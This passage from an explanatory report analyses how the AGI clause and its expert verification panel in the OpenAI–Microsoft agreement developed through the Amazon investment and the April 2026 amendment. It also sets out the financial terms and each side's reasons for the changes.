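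| Hendrycks and colleagues | Probably not AGI, but without a published score for current models | Evidence that a model can store new memories over the long term and has closed its other gaps |

### What Altman and Nadella said about AGI

Altman has often called AGI a poor term while suggesting that it is near. In January 2025 he wrote that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI "as we have traditionally understood it". On the day of the October agreement, according to *OpenAI has an AGI problem*, he called the term "hugely overloaded" and described AGI as a process that would take a number of years. He preferred a more specific goal, a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028. The Decoder noted that Altman and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had yet to define this goal too and planned to do so later.

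His estimates of how near AGI was also varied. He told Forbes that "we basically have built AGI, or very close to it", and a few days later called this "a spiritual statement, not a literal one", according to TechYes' *Sam Altman kinda-sorta-almost declares AGI* (2026). He added that AGI would still take "a lot of medium-sized breakthroughs". In New Delhi in February 2026, he said that it felt "pretty close at this point", according to Tech Newsday's *Sam Altman says world "not prepared" as AGI feels close* (2026).

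Shortly before the release of GPT-6 Astra, Altman called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term" and said it was "sort of" here or at least close, according to Information Age. He also said that declaring it would have no significance. This was easier to say because, since April 2026, a declaration no longer affected what OpenAI owed Microsoft.

Nadella was more consistently skeptical. He had dismissed companies' own claims to have reached AGI as "nonsensical benchmark hacking" and proposed 10 percent economic growth as a test instead. The Decoder's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella says self-claiming AGI is "nonsensical benchmark hacking"* put growth in developed countries at about 2 percent, roughly a fifth of his threshold. In a later interview he said that AI was "still early innings", according to Windows Central. When he and Altman discussed the October agreement on the BG2 podcast, they offered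 no shared definition or timeline for AGI.

### Arguments for and against a panel

The main argument for a panel is that OpenAI should not be the only judge of a claim that could save it billions of dollars. *OpenAI has an AGI problem* made a broader case for outside experts, because an announcement of AGI could move financial markets. The reaction to GPT-6 Astra supports the case for outside experts. Three days after the release, Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker and major OpenAI partner Nvidia, wrote that "AGI has arrived". According to Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, the AI researcher Gary Marcus replied that Huang had given "no evidence and no definitions" and accused him of trying to settle a scientific question "by corporate fiat".

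A panel also had a practical advantage, because its specialists could test a model themselves. Under the earlier arrangement, Microsoft could challenge a declaration of AGI only in court, where a judge would have had to choose between the two companies' hired experts.

Critics objected that two companies were privately defining a milestone that matters to everyone. The Decoder wrote that AGI had turned from a scientific goal into "a bargaining chip", and that the companies with the most at stake would make the decision without public standards or independent oversight.

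One reply is that companies may define words however they like in their own contracts, and that the panel's finding would have bound only OpenAI and Microsoft. The two companies also wanted opposite answers, so neither could easily have filled the panel with people who favored its side. Their opposing interests would have protected each company from the other, but done little for anyone else. Investors and governments would have heard that independent experts had verified AGI without knowing what the experts meant by it. The companies could have answered much of this criticism by publishing the definition and the panel's reasons, without revealing how the models worked.

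Johnson told Information Age that there is "no sufficiently stable definition or measurement construct" by which to judge whether Astra is AGI, and a panel would have had the same problem. Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the AI institute at the University of New South Wales, doubts that there will ever be a single test for AGI. Brockman had celebrated Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark that compares AI with human performance. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, called the results "meaningful progress" but said it was not claiming that Astra was AGI.

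The lack of a single test is also a reason to use a panel. Experts can weigh several kinds of evidence, while a benchmark score written into the contract would have given OpenAI a target to train for. But experts can change their standards. Forrester argues that independent commentators keep moving the threshold for AGI toward superintelligence. Its example is Marcus, who helped write the Hendrycks definition but later turned to ten requirements from a bet, several of them closer to superintelligence. A panel member who raised the threshold this way would have helped Microsoft, even without any tie to the company.

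## What became of the panel?

OpenAI did not formally declare AGI in the six months after October 2025, so the panel had nothing to verify. During that time, OpenAI signed a deal with Amazon that tested the limits of Microsoft's exclusive rights. The April 2026 amendment then ended those rights and set a fixed end date for OpenAI's payments, which left the panel with little or nothing to decide.

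### The Amazon deal and the February statement

On 27 February 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that Amazon would invest $50 billion in the company. The two already had a $38 billion cloud contract, which they expanded by $100 billion over eight years. Amazon Web Services (AWS), which competes directly with Microsoft's Azure, would offer a "Stateful Runtime Environment", software in which AI agents built on OpenAI's models can remember earlier work. AWS would also be the only outside cloud company to sell Frontier, OpenAI's platform for managing teams of agents.

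Microsoft still had API exclusivity, so outsiders could reasonably ask whether the contract permitted this partnership. OpenAI and Microsoft wrote in a joint statement the same day that their agreements had always contemplated such partnerships and that Azure remained the exclusive cloud for "stateless" APIs (OpenAI, 2026). The October announcement had not limited the exclusivity to stateless APIs, but Altman had done so on a podcast a few days later. In the February statement, the companies used his narrower term and presented it as the existing arrangement.

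The distinction between stateless and stateful is hard to apply. A language model usually has no memory of its own, so the software around it stores the earlier conversation and sends it back with each new request. A stateful product can therefore be many stateless requests plus a memory. The companies wrote that any stateless calls resulting from the Amazon partnership would run on Azure, but did not say whether this included requests from inside the new AWS product. Frontier would also stay on Azure, even when AWS sold it.

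Under the statement, Microsoft kept its exclusive license and its share of OpenAI's revenue, including revenue from sales through other clouds such as AWS. The companies added that the contractual definition of AGI, and the process for deciding whether OpenAI had achieved it, "remains the same".

### Did Amazon's money depend on AGI?

The sentence about AGI may have been a response to news reports. Two days earlier, The Information's *Amazon’s $50 Billion Investment in OpenAI Could Hinge on IPO, AGI* had raised the possibility that a contract with another investor, Amazon, would also include an AGI test. According to The Standard's *Amazon’s US$50 billion OpenAI investment may depend on IPO or AGI*, Amazon would pay $15 billion at once and the other $35 billion only if OpenAI reached an AGI milestone or pursued an initial public offering (IPO), a company's first sale of shares on a stock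 market. Reuters could not verify this, and the terms were still under negotiation.

Amazon's filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) confirmed part of the story. GeekWire found that Amazon could buy the remaining $35 billion of shares whenever it liked, but that either of two events would force it to buy them:

- A stock market listing. Once OpenAI had filed for one confidentially and notified Amazon, Amazon would have four weeks from the notice, or five business days from the public filing if that came later.
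- A "Mandatory Funding Event", after which Amazon would have five business days. Amazon redacted the definition.

The obligation would expire at the end of 2028. The Verge and others speculated that the redacted event was AGI. Altman told CNBC, "We're not doing new deals that stop when AGI gets reached", which GeekWire took as a sign that the speculation was wrong. But his remark was about deals that stop when OpenAI reaches AGI, not deals that pay out then, so it does not rule out the milestone that The Information described.

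Amazon invested another $13.7 billion in OpenAI in the second quarter of 2026 and the last $21.3 billion after 30 June, according to PYMNTS's *Amazon Completes $50 Billion Investment in OpenAI*. OpenAI had not gone public, and Amazon gave no reason for paying. The $13.7 billion was probably voluntary, because a Mandatory Funding Event would have required Amazon to buy all the remaining shares within days. The final payment could have been voluntary too, so it is poor evidence that OpenAI had met an AGI milestone, or that the contract contained one.

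### The April 2026 amendment

Two months after insisting that nothing had changed, OpenAI (2026) and Microsoft announced an amended agreement.

| Term | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's license to models and products | Through 2032, exclusive until AGI | Through 2032, non-exclusive |
| OpenAI's revenue share payments | Until verification, or through 2030 according to Nadella | Through 2030 at the same percentage, up to a total cap |
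| Microsoft's revenue share payments to OpenAI | Not mentioned | Ended |
| Cloud services | API exclusive to Azure until AGI | All products on any cloud, but first on Azure |
| Research IP | Until verification or through 2030 | Not mentioned |
| Compute thresholds | Until OpenAI declared AGI | Not mentioned |
| Expert panel | Would verify a declaration | Not mentioned |

Azure has the right to receive OpenAI's products first unless Microsoft "cannot and chooses not to support the necessary capabilities". Read literally, this odd wording lets OpenAI launch a product elsewhere first only if Microsoft is both unable and unwilling to support it.

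The companies did not give the size of the cap, but press reports put it at $38 billion. At the reported rate of 20 percent, OpenAI would reach the cap after earning $190 billion in revenue. How much the cap saves OpenAI depends on how fast its revenue grows. The companies did not specify whether the cap counts payments made before the amendment. The following figures assume that it does not.

| OpenAI's average annual revenue, May 2026 to December 2030 | Payments without a cap | Saving from the cap |
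|---|---|---|
| $25 billion | About $23 billion | None |
| $50 billion | About $47 billion | About $9 billion |
| $100 billion | About $93 billion | About $55 billion |

The cap partly replaces the old AGI clause. If OpenAI built a system that could do most human work, its revenue would probably rise sharply and it would finish paying Microsoft early. Nobody would have to decide whether the system was AGI, because the accounts would show when the payments had reached the limit. But OpenAI could also reach the cap by selling enough subscriptions to models that fall well short of AGI.

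### Did the AGI clause end?

The companies wrote that OpenAI's payments would continue "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison tentatively concluded from this phrase that the AGI clause was no longer in effect. The Verge and The Information reached the same conclusion.

AGI can almost certainly no longer end the payments. It is a form of technological progress, so a contract that still let it end them would contradict the announcement. Microsoft's exclusive rights were to last until AGI, but the companies ended them in April without waiting for it.

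The panel may still matter for research IP, which covers OpenAI's confidential methods. Under the October terms, Microsoft would have lost access to these methods once the panel verified AGI, and the April announcement does not mention this access. An amendment normally keeps in force any terms it does not change, so unless the unpublished text also changed the research terms, OpenAI could still declare AGI, ask the panel to verify it and stop sharing its methods with Microsoft before the end of 2030. Alternatively, the companies may have removed the panel and given the research rights a fixed end date, which would fit their stated aim to "simplify" the partnership.

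Most people understood the AGI clause as a way for OpenAI to stop paying Microsoft and end Microsoft's exclusivity. That option is almost certainly gone, though the panel may still formally exist.

Microsoft's regulatory filings have not resolved the uncertainty. A note to the accounts in its *Form 10-K* (2026), the annual report for the year to June, covers the October 2025 agreement and the recapitalization but leaves out the April amendment, AGI and the panel. The omission is weak evidence either way, because the note is meant to explain how Microsoft accounts for its investment.

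A prospectus from OpenAI could be more useful, because companies that sell shares to the public usually have to describe their most important contracts and often have to publish them. OpenAI announced on 8 June 2026 that it had filed confidentially for a listing. The filing would have to become public at least 15 days before OpenAI began marketing the shares to investors, and there was no sign of a public version by early December.

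### Why the companies changed the contract

OpenAI's need to sell through other clouds is the best-supported explanation, because the amendment allowed it to do so. Many businesses prefer to buy AI from the cloud company that already stores their data, so an OpenAI model available only through Azure was at a disadvantage with customers of Amazon or Google. In *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (O'Brien, 2026), the Emarketer analyst Nate Elliott described OpenAI as losing its early lead with consumers and businesses to Google and Anthropic.

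The Amazon deal made the problem urgent. While Azure had exclusive rights to stateless APIs, each new AWS product could have led to a dispute over what counted as stateless. With up to $50 billion of investment and $100 billion of cloud spending at stake, neither OpenAI nor Amazon would have wanted a court to decide this. The amendment removed that risk by letting OpenAI sell all its products on any cloud.

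The planned listing is also a plausible reason, though the evidence is mostly timing. OpenAI announced its filing six weeks after the amendment. Under the October terms, it would have had to tell investors that a large expense might disappear if a panel with unpublished rules agreed that OpenAI had built AGI. Any optimistic remark by Altman about AGI could have affected the share price. A capped payment with an end date is much easier to value. But OpenAI did not appear to be in a hurry to list. It said it had not decided on timing and that "it may be a while", since some of its plans would be easier to carry out as a private company.

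OpenAI and Microsoft gave "flexibility, certainty" as their aims and mentioned the "greater predictability" of the new terms. These aims match what they agreed, which gave OpenAI flexibility and both companies more certainty about the payments.

Microsoft gave up its exclusive rights, so OpenAI can now license its models to Microsoft's competitors. Microsoft's income from the revenue share is also capped. In return, Microsoft stopped paying OpenAI a share of its own revenue, and a finding of AGI will no longer end OpenAI's payments to Microsoft.

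OpenAI gave up the income from Microsoft and the chance to end its own payments early by having AGI verified. That chance may not have been worth much, because OpenAI would have had to persuade a panel whose standards might have been strict, and the payments were due to end in 2030 anyway. In return, OpenAI gained the right to sell on every cloud, which was valuable immediately.

Microsoft could also compromise more easily because the revenue share was a fairly small part of what it earned from OpenAI. Microsoft recorded $24.1 billion of revenue from OpenAI in the year to June 2026, including a revenue share that was probably about $5 billion a year. Most of the rest was presumably payment for Azure, which OpenAI would need whether or not it reached AGI.

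### The position in December 2026

Microsoft still has its license through 2032, and OpenAI still owes it a share of revenue through 2030. New investors had reduced Microsoft's stake in OpenAI from about 27 percent to about 25 percent by the end of June. At the $852 billion valuation that O'Brien reported, 25 percent would be worth about $213 billion, compared with $135 billion for the larger stake in October 2025.

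The April announcement does not mention OpenAI's promise to buy $250 billion of Azure services, but that promise is probably still in force. At the end of June, Microsoft had $678 billion of signed commercial contracts still to fulfill, more than it had reported six months earlier. If OpenAI had canceled most of its order, this figure would almost certainly have fallen.

Microsoft probably also remains free to pursue AGI, since neither company has announced any new restriction, and it has been doing so. *Microsoft Reduces OpenAI Dependency With In-House Frontier Models* (Sweezy, June 2026) described the company as free to compete directly with OpenAI. Microsoft's in-house models are called MAI, like the superintelligence team that Suleyman leads. In July, Microsoft told analysts that its Maia 200 chip was running both MAI and OpenAI models. It had also invested $5 billion in Anthropic in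 2025, so it now has stakes in two leading AI developers while building its own models.

Brockman personally believes OpenAI has reached AGI, but there is no public record of the company declaring AGI under the contract or asking a panel to verify such a declaration. Neither company has announced further changes to the agreement since April.
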